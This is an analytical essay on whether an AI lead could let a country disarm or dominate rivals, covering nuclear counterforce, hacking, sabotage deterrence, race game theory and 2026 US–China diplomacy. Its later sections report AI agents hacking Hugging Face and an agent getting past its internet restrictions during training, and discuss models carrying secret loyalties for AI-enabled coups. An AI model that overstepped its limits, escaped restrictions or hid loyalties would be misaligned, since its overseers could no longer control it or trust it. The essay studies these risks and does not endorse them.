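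Strategists disagree about whether an attacker needs to destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons. Winter-Levy describes one view, common among academics, that a tenth of Russia's or China's weapons would do so much damage that destroying the other nine-tenths would hardly matter. The other view, which has long influenced American policy, is that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. This second view is surely right once nuclear war is unavoidable, but it is a much weaker reason to start one, because a leading country that did not attack would keep all its cities. Eisenhower decided against attacking in 1953, when the risk to American cities was still small.

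### Finding submarines

Nuclear weapons are hardest to find when they are on submarines. Seawater blocks radar, the oceans cover about 140 million square miles, and modern submarines are so quiet that a British one and a French one collided in the Atlantic in 2009.

AI could help find submarines by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites. Pimpale proposes a large constellation of radar satellites, which can sometimes detect the wake a moving submarine leaves on the surface. Other satellites would use lasers, which he says can detect submarines down to 200 metres in clear weather. Because the satellites would detect each submarine only intermittently, underwater drones would follow it. The United States plans to launch its first satellite for a radar constellation in 2028. But following every submarine at once would take an enormous number of drones, and current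 drones lack the endurance and cannot communicate secretly over long distances.

A navy that knew about the search could jam the sensors or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Russia and China can also keep their submarines near home, where they are easier to protect. Fearon mentions a suggestion that countries could put missile submarines in large lakes, such as Russia's Lake Baikal, beyond the reach of enemy navies.

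The United States became surprisingly good at tracking Soviet submarines between the 1960s and the 1980s. Soviet submarines were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic, and the Soviet navy was slow to respond. This is good evidence that a leader can hold an advantage under the sea for years. But the United States never came close to being able to destroy the whole Soviet arsenal, which also included land-based missiles. Tom Stefanick, whose study Winter-Levy recommends, expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another 20 years.

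An attacker is more likely to destroy every target when there are fewer of them. To have a 95 per cent chance of sinking all five submarines in a fleet, it needs a 99 per cent chance of sinking each. Britain keeps all its nuclear weapons on submarines and normally has only one on patrol, so an attacker would need to find just that one and strike the rest in port. Smaller nuclear powers could therefore lose their second-strike capability long before Russia or China. But missing even one submarine could be catastrophic, because a submarine can carry 100 warheads or more.

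### Finding mobile launchers

Russia and China also carry nuclear missiles on large trucks, which they can move between hiding places. AI is well suited to looking for them, because satellites already collect more images than analysts can examine. The sooner an attacker can act on an image, the smaller the area it has to search or bomb. If a launcher can travel at speed *v* and the attacker last saw it a time *t* ago, it must be somewhere within an area of

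$$A = \pi (vt)^2$$

A launcher moving at 60 kilometres an hour could be anywhere in an area of about 2,800 square kilometres half an hour after the attacker saw it. If AI cuts that delay to three minutes, the area falls to 28 square kilometres, which a few nuclear weapons could cover.

The defender can cheaply enlarge the area again. A launcher that drives twice as fast can hide in an area four times as large. Thomas MacDonald, another specialist Winter-Levy and Lalwani cite, suggests hanging netting over roads and building decoys. If a country with 100 launchers built 900 decoys that the attacker couldn't tell from real launchers, the attacker would need ten times as many weapons. A follower can do all of this without AI as good as the leader's.

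Edward Geist of RAND goes further, arguing that combining so many uncertain signals may be a problem that no computer, however advanced, can solve, especially when the enemy is using AI to design its deceptions. Winter-Levy is not sure he would go that far. Proofs that a problem is intractable usually concern its hardest cases, and an attacker needs good answers only in the cases it meets, although the defender would be trying to make those cases as hard as possible.

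### Command systems and missile defence

An attacker might try to block the order to retaliate. The American network for controlling nuclear weapons has more than 150 systems, some in the air or in space, and some countries have command bunkers 700 metres underground. AI can't do much against a bunker if its location is already known and no bomb can reach it.

Even a completely successful attack might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that an attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to launch its missiles if its leaders were dead. An attacker would have to assume that its rivals had something similar.

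With a good missile defence, an attacker's first strike wouldn't have to be perfect. If the strike destroyed 95 of 100 launchers on average and each survivor fired one warhead, interceptors would need a 99 per cent chance of stopping each warhead to have a 95 per cent chance of stopping them all. Against 100 warheads from one surviving submarine, the same interceptors would have only a 37 per cent chance of stopping them all.

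No country today has a missile defense that could stop an attack by a major nuclear power. Warheads travel through space at about 20 times the speed of sound, often surrounded by decoys that cost much less than an interceptor. Winter-Levy says the United States is discussing a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and could perhaps stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's.

Pimpale thinks AI could make missile defence affordable. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, so the defence loses. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000, the leader could easily build more interceptors than its rival could build missiles. But that is a hundredfold reduction, and he predicts only a tenfold one, which would bring the interceptor to $1 million, the same as the missile. The leader would also need extra interceptors, because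 some would miss or hit decoys.

Even a tenfold fall in costs may be optimistic. Pimpale examines the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly, and finds that making and launching things accounts for between 31 and 51 per cent of their spending. Even if AI did all their research and administration for free, those costs would remain. To cut total costs to a tenth, the companies would also have to make and launch things for roughly 70 to 80 per cent less. That may be possible for some parts, such as the instruments satellites use to find their orientation, which can cost over $100,000 but contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of components. But cheaper engineering won't by itself reduce the cost of steel, fuel and test flights.

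His example also assumes the rival's costs stay the same. A rival six months behind would soon have AI good enough to make its own missiles and decoys cheaper, so the leader would need a lead of years. Even a perfect shield against missiles would not stop other weapons. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to cross an ocean, and Fearon suggests that a desperate government might smuggle small nuclear weapons into the leader's cities in advance.

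### Hacking and a lead of months

Hacking is the most likely way to use a lead of only a few months, because it needs no new factories. The AI Security Institute found that open-weight models lag by four to seven months on cyber tasks. A leader could use that time because *D*, the time to deploy in the first section's inequality, is close to zero for hacking. When a company restricts access to a model that is good at hacking, as Anthropic did with Mythos, it gives others time to repair their software before attackers have an equally good model.

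But every repair takes away a flaw the leader could have used against a rival. A government that wanted to attack would have to keep the flaws secret, and since both sides use much of the same software, its own hospitals and companies would stay exposed. The US National Security Agency took this risk with a flaw in Microsoft Windows that it kept secret for years. Hackers published the agency's tool for exploiting it in April 2017. A month later, North Korean hackers used the tool in an attack that disrupted hospitals across Britain.

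Nuclear command systems are among the best-protected networks in the world, and many are isolated from the internet. Pimpale doubts that a leader could take over a rival's warning system outright, but thinks abilities like those Mythos demonstrated could confuse or delay it. Even a short delay could help an attacker that was ready to strike the rival's nuclear weapons. If the attacker didn't strike, the rival would repair its systems and know that someone had tried to disarm it. To be ready in time, the attacker would also have to break into the network early and stay there for months, during which the rival may find the intrusion and take it for the start of a nuclear attack.

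Russia's invasion of Ukraine shows how short the benefit of a cyberattack can be. About an hour before troops crossed the border in February 2022, Russian hackers disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems, including some used by Ukraine's armed forces. Ukraine began receiving replacement equipment from SpaceX within days, and Russia failed to take Kyiv.

The leading country might also lose control of its own AI hackers. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's AI agents hacked the company Hugging Face as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules. A government would take an enormous risk by using such agents to hack systems connected to another country's nuclear weapons.

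Winter-Levy and Lalwani are less confident about deterrence if AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it in weeks or months. A rival would notice if the leader filled the oceans with sensors, but it might not notice a sudden improvement in how well AI could interpret the satellite images and intercepted signals the leader was already collecting. The rival's launchers could then become easy to find before it had any reason to build decoys. Winter-Levy still expects testing, changes in military doctrine and political doubts to slow the leader down. Lalwani asks whether a president would trust an AI system to have located all of China's nuclear weapons.

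Some people think this analysis is too limited because a superintelligence might invent something nobody has imagined. Rendall and colleagues compare people guessing whether it could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them, and add that a threat can be likely even if it is hard to conceive of. Fearon objects that if AI may have any power that physics allows, no policy could protect against it and there is little left to discuss. Both points are fair. The possibility of an unknown weapon is a reason to doubt that deterrence will last forever, but it doesn't show whether a six-month lead would be long enough to build one.

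### Power short of a disarming attack

A leader that could not disarm its rival might still try to bully it. Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the outcome. A confrontation between nuclear powers is more like an auction. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more can win even if it is much weaker.

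North Korea is the best example of a nuclear-armed state resisting much richer rivals. The United States and South Korea could not make it give up its nuclear weapons, even though their combined economies are about 1,000 times as large as its own. That is ten times the gap Sytsma used to define lasting economic dominance. Wealth alone would therefore give an AI leader much less power over China than Sytsma's threshold might suggest.

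A leader could get more from AI in disputes its rival cares less about. Fearon accepts that better targeting, or being able to disable an enemy's communications while protecting one's own, could help a country take or defend territory of secondary importance. An American president might use such an advantage to stop an invasion of Taiwan, which would be a major military success but would leave China with its laboratories and data centres.

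Forcing China to stop developing AI would be much harder. If Chinese leaders accepted the argument for racing, that whoever wins will dominate the world, they would regard an order to stop as a threat to their survival and might risk nuclear war to resist it. If they thought AI was just another profitable industry, they might give in more easily, but the leading country would then have much less reason to threaten them.

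### Could a company take power through a state?

AI companies have no armies or nuclear weapons, so they could gain this kind of power only through a government. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which Fearon cites in Kreps and colleagues, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought consider a more direct route than the lobbying Kokotajlo had in mind. They think the head of an AI company, a head of state or a senior military officer might seize power with a workforce of AI systems loyal only to that person. Others might find this loyalty hard to detect, and the systems might control armies of robots and drones.

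Coups have always needed people to carry them out. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners sent tanks into Moscow, but an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament and the coup collapsed within three days. Robots trained to obey one person would not refuse such an order. Aschenbrenner fears that they would also free dictators from worrying about disloyal troops or popular rebellions.

A company that trained the armed forces' AI would have an opportunity that earlier plotters lacked. If it could build a secret loyalty into a model, and the model passed the government's tests, the company might gain control of the weapons without persuading any soldiers. But this could happen only if the armed forces had already handed much of their fighting to machines and depended heavily on one supplier. In 2026 several companies have models of similar quality, so a government can buy from more than one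 and use each company's AI to check the others'. It would lose that protection if one company pulled far ahead.

Until then, the government has the advantage. Its police and soldiers could confiscate the company's data centres, as Christiano expected, since these are at known addresses and need a constant supply of electricity. A president who already commands the armed forces is also much better placed than a company head to carry out a coup, and might find it more useful to enlist an AI company than to fight it.

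Whoever took over the American government in this way would control the country's weapons and AI, but China and Russia could still retaliate.

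## What would rivals do while an AI leader was ahead?

A leader that cannot disarm its rivals still has to decide what to do before they catch up. In *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, the essayist Gwern Branwen raises this problem with people who want the United States to race China to artificial general intelligence. He grants that the United States might well get there first, by a year or at most two. China's leaders would then see that it was possible, declare an emergency and start a crash programme. Branwen asks what the United States would do with its lead. If it did nothing, China would get there too.

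He thinks the leaders of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, should have asked the same question once they knew that neither Germany nor Japan had a serious rival programme.

### Attack, coerce, bargain, share or outgrow

Branwen considers whether the United States could hack Chinese AI programmes on a huge scale, or bomb them with United Nations approval, which China could veto. Hardly anyone openly proposes attacking a rival to protect a lead. In 2023 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in TIME that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike, but he wanted them to do so to enforce a worldwide ban that would also bind the United States.

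Coercion has more supporters. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes a 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wanted a coalition of democracies to gain military superiority through AI. He hoped this would lead to an "eternal 1991", a world in which democracies stay as far ahead as they were when the Soviet Union collapsed. The coalition would also offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported it. Aschenbrenner would have the United States bargain directly with China once China could see that it had lost. The United States would promise to leave the Chinese government alone and share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and in return China would accept limits on its own AI.

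Such a bargain has a commitment problem, because China would have much less reason to respect the limits once it could catch up. Before losing its lead, the leader would need to have inspectors in place or some other leverage over its rival.

Another possibility is to share the technology. Branwen mentions buying off the Chinese government by licensing the technology to it. Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed in 2023 that a single multinational project should do all the most advanced work, so that no country would be ahead.

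The leader could also try to outgrow its rivals. Tom Davidson thinks this would take a large effort to stop technology from spreading. One year is far too short for this. If the American economy grew by 10 per cent in that year while China's grew by 3 per cent, the ratio between them would shift by only about 7 per cent.

Branwen dismisses the idea of asking the AI for a plan. He argues that AI will not help if the only plans that would work are ones people already refuse to carry out. He slightly overstates this, because leaders would be more willing to stop a rival if they could do it without killing anyone. But nobody can be sure before the race starts that they will have such an option.

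### Why a rival might not wait

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, doubt that rivals would let the leader stay ahead for a year. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that a rival government would see a project close to superintelligence as a threat to its survival. If the leader kept control of its AI, the rival would be at the leader's mercy, and if the leader lost control, the AI might destroy everyone, including the rival. The rival would therefore try to stop the project early.

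They think stopping such a project would be much easier than protecting it. A rival would start by spying. It could then bribe or blackmail employees, or hack the training process so that the finished model performed poorly. If that failed, it could openly attack the cooling systems or nearby power plants. They doubt that any rival would need missiles, which would be among the most extreme options.

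Since each side could do this to the other, neither could expect to complete a bid for dominance. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls this standoff "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The threat is meant to work without anyone carrying it out, as nuclear deterrence does.

They reject an American attempt at monopoly because it relies on China accepting permanent inferiority without a fight. They also reject a moratorium, because armed forces want the abilities it would forbid and, without a way to verify compliance, each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret.

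### Could a rival see it coming?

A government can use sabotage as a deterrent only if it recognises a bid for dominance in time. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that this is harder than the strategy's proponents admit. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that warns of human extinction from AI, similarly objects in *Refining MAIM* that the red lines are unclear and impossible to monitor.

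False alarms would be a serious problem even with good spies. Suppose there are 20 large AI projects with ordinary aims and one that is a bid for dominance. Suppose also that the spies recognise a real bid 90 per cent of the time and wrongly accuse an ordinary project 5 per cent of the time. On average, they would raise one false alarm and 0.9 correct ones, so slightly more than half of their alarms would be false.

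Hendrycks and his co-authors answer that a project this large would be hard to hide from hackers and spies. They also suggest inspections by AI systems, which could confirm that a project was respecting agreed limits without revealing its code. Inspections would help a great deal if both governments allowed them. If they didn't, each government could still use satellites to measure a data centre's size and heat, but not to find out whether its chips were being used to serve customers or to train a superintelligence.

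### Would sabotage work?

Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, doubts that sabotage would work, and MIRI questions whether it could deny a rival progress. A company can keep copies of a model in many places, and its researchers would still remember their methods if a data centre burned down. A rival would also have to hit several companies, because OpenAI and Anthropic are almost level and crippling only one would set the United States back very little.

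Even effective sabotage might only slow a project down. If each attack sets the project back by three months and the attacker needs six months to prepare the next, the project would still advance at half its normal speed. At that rate, a leader 12 months ahead would lose its lead in two years if only the follower used sabotage. If both used it, the lead would last longer, because both would move at half speed and the follower would need two years instead of one to reach the point where the leader stands now.

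*Superintelligence Strategy* deals mainly with a different worry, that the leader could protect its data centres by burying them. It argues that burying them would make construction take three to five times as long and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and that rivals could attack before the site was finished. This is a good answer on missile attacks, but it doesn't address backup copies or a second company that is just as far ahead.

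### Would it lead to war?

A government might treat an attack on its most important data centre as an act of war. A secret attack might instead lead both sides to expect to win a confrontation. Rendall and colleagues warn that a country could enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already compromised its systems.

Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to discuss the ladder in advance, so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a wider war. They also want large data centres placed far from cities, to reduce the number of people an attack might kill. MIRI still expects deterrence to be volatile, because the stakes would be immense and neither side could be sure of the other's progress.

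In reply to such criticism, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned an AI lead into a permanent advantage. They think threats of sabotage are likely whether or not anyone adopts a deterrence doctrine, so governments should make those threats more stable. This is a good reason to prepare for sabotage, but weaker evidence that the threat would make anyone stop pursuing such an advantage. Governments have secretly attacked one another's nuclear programmes dozens of times, and ten states still built nuclear weapons.

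### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman argue that the usual reason for racing to build superintelligence is also the best reason not to. People who want the United States to race assume that superintelligence will give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that other governments know this. If so, those governments have good reason to attack the American project. A nuclear-armed rival might prefer the risk of a limited war to permanent subjection.

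If the project survived, the United States might lose control of a system that, by assumption, could defeat any army. If it kept control, the few people in charge would have a decisive advantage over their fellow citizens as well as over China, so the race might end the democracy it was meant to protect.

The United States gains little by being first if China can steal the project's work through spying, but preventing that theft gives China more reason to use force.

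Katzke and Futerman consider three reasons a rival might not attack the leader. The rival might not understand the importance of superintelligence, but then it would not be racing either, and the United States would have no reason to hurry. The United States might keep its progress secret, but they think rivals would notice its data centres, electricity use and researchers. A rival that thought it could win might keep racing instead of attacking, but the race would then be too close for anyone to spare time for safety.

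The answer about an unaware rival is the least convincing. A government may race while its rival is unaware because it expects the rival to notice later. In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues wrote that China did not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and Branwen expects China to start once it sees the Americans succeed.

Secrecy may also be easier than Katzke and Futerman suggest. The leader can leave its data centres in plain view and hide only how good its newest model is. Anthropic had Mythos before the public rankings could include it. If AI improved very quickly, a few months of secrecy might be enough.

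### Does restraint hand over the lead?

Whether two governments can avoid a race depends on what each would do if it trusted the other to hold back. In a prisoner's dilemma, each does better by racing, whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither raced. *Against racing to AGI* uses one set of numbers to illustrate the view that the race to AGI is a prisoner's dilemma, then rejects that view. Katzke and Futerman think the situation is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. The table shows what one country gets under each set of numbers.

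| Outcome for one country | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 10 |
| It races and the other holds back | 4 | 2 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| It holds back and the other races | 0 | 0 |

If *q* is the chance that the other country will hold back, restraint pays in the trust dilemma when

$$10q > 2q + (1-q)$$

That is true whenever *q* is more than one in nine, or about 11 per cent. Katzke and Futerman conclude that inspections need not be perfect, because even modest confidence that the other side will hold back would be enough. The threshold depends heavily on the 10, which they chose as an illustration. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, a country would need to think the other was more likely than not to hold back.

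Critics reply that a country that stops alone gives its rival the lead. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote in 2025 that a one-sided halt would "hand an enormous advantage to China". A hypothetical example in *The Manhattan Trap* shows why this objection is strong. The United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so a government concerned only with national survival would build.

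An agreement would therefore have to bring that 20 per cent below 10 per cent. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic because the largest data centres are easy to spot. They admit that checking would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or needed far fewer chips.

### When is pausing rational?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calculates how bad a catastrophe would have to be for a country to do better by pausing. In the paper's model, a country that wins the race safely gets a payoff of 1. A country that loses to a safe winner gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage, so the loser gets nothing if *W* is 1 and as much as the winner if *W* is 0. If the winner loses control of its superintelligence, both countries get −*C*. *C* can be much larger than 1, since extinction may be far worse than winning is good.

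A country that races has a 15 per cent chance of losing control if it wins. A country that pauses has no such risk but is less likely to win. Let *P* be its chance of winning if both countries do the same thing, *r* the 15 per cent risk, and *σ* the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. If the other country pauses, pausing is better when

$$C > \frac{W(1-P)(1-e^{-r/\sigma})}{r} - 1$$

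If the other country races, pausing is better only when

$$C > \frac{(1-r)W(1-P)(e^{r/\sigma}-1)}{r} - 1$$

For two evenly matched countries with *W* = 1 and *σ* = 0.1, the first threshold is about 1.6 and the second about 8.9. The table shows what a country can expect for three values of *C*.

| What the two countries do | *C* = 1 | *C* = 4 | *C* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
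| It races, the other pauses | 0.57 | 0.20 | −0.53 |
| It pauses, the other races | 0.06 | −0.31 | −1.04 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.18 | −1.08 |

When *C* is 1, racing is better whatever the other country does, so both race and get 0.28, though they could have had 0.50 by both pausing. When *C* is 4, each wants to do whatever the other does, as in a trust dilemma. When *C* is 10, pausing is better even against a country that races.

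Unequal countries behave differently. Suppose the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both raced or both paused, and *C* is 2. The leader will pause even if the follower races, because it is likely to win anyway and wants to win safely. The follower will race, because it has little chance otherwise. The leader's chance of winning then falls to about 62 per cent. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome subversion, and it is what opponents of a one-sided pause fear.

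The model also seems to contradict *The Manhattan Trap*. In the model, raising *W* raises both thresholds, so a more decisive advantage gives each country more reason to race. Katzke and Futerman reach the opposite conclusion because they include the danger that a rival will attack, which the model leaves out. They also expect that AI powerful enough to give a decisive advantage would be harder to control and more destructive if it escaped, which would raise *C* along with *W*.

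The model's results depend heavily on several assumptions. The 15 per cent risk comes from surveys in which many AI researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of disaster, and such surveys are little more than informed guesses. The model also assumes that a pause removes the whole risk, although nobody knows whether more time would make superintelligence completely safe. Finally, the race ends when one country finishes, so the model does not cover the year Branwen asks about, though Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that the loser might go on to build its own.

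### The pauses of 2026

AI companies paused some training in 2026 without first waiting for their rivals to agree. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. Anthropic said in August that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. After an OpenAI agent got past its internet restrictions during training in September, OpenAI said it would pause training and tool use for its most capable models, and would resume training only when it was confident in new safeguards. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

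These pauses show that a company will give up time when the danger of losing control of its AI becomes real. Two weeks is a substantial delay, since the top-ranked model typically holds its place for about seven weeks. But the companies were responding to their own accidents, and their competitors kept going. Google announced a new leading model on 30 September, days after OpenAI's second pause.

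By February, Anthropic had already dropped a pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. It would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. This resembles the leader in the model, which can be cautious only while it is well ahead.

In his September essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Amodei called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, agreement within the industry on how fast to go, and international cooperation. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, promised to match that. So the two leading companies agreed that someone should control the pace, but neither promised the other that it would slow down. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, suggested that the industry did not need to slow down.

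### Talks between the United States and China

In late September Donald Trump and Xi Jinping set up what the White House called the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The talks are less ambitious than the name suggests. Trump dislikes the term AI and uses "super intelligence" for all of it, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), while the Chinese statement calls the talks an AI dialogue. The two governments also agreed to create a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they were still setting it up. He also expected them to compare methods of testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, Russia's state news service.

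A channel for the United States and China to report AI incidents to each other could prevent a war that began when one mistook an accident for an attack. If an American company's AI agents escaped and attacked a Chinese hospital, the United States could explain that it had not ordered the attack. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo points out that each government would first have to make its own companies report such incidents. The channel would not reveal secret projects, however, and a government that was sabotaging its rival could use it to call the damage an accident.

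Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed not to launch any major military operation without a human involved (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). China's state news agency gave a more general account, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control (quoted in Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Joe Biden and Xi had agreed in 2024 that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and the American version extends that idea to major military operations.

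Neither agreement limits how powerful an AI either country may build. The United States tightened its chip restrictions three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Bessent said the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead. At the summit of Pacific countries in Shenzhen, Trump said he would not allow any global regulation "to control or stifle" the technology, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Roussel and colleagues think governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, but most of their evidence is from 2023 and 2024.

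American policy in late 2026 is therefore to stay ahead, slow China down and talk about accidents. This may extend the one-year lead Branwen describes, but it does not settle what the United States would do with that lead. China promotes open-source AI and offers help to developing countries, which gives those countries a reason to resist an American monopoly.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks September's limited results may be about the most the two countries can achieve. He also thinks China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up. By Katzke and Futerman's reasoning, that belief gives China a reason to keep competing instead of attacking. If the chip restrictions work and the gap grows from months to years, China may lose that reason.
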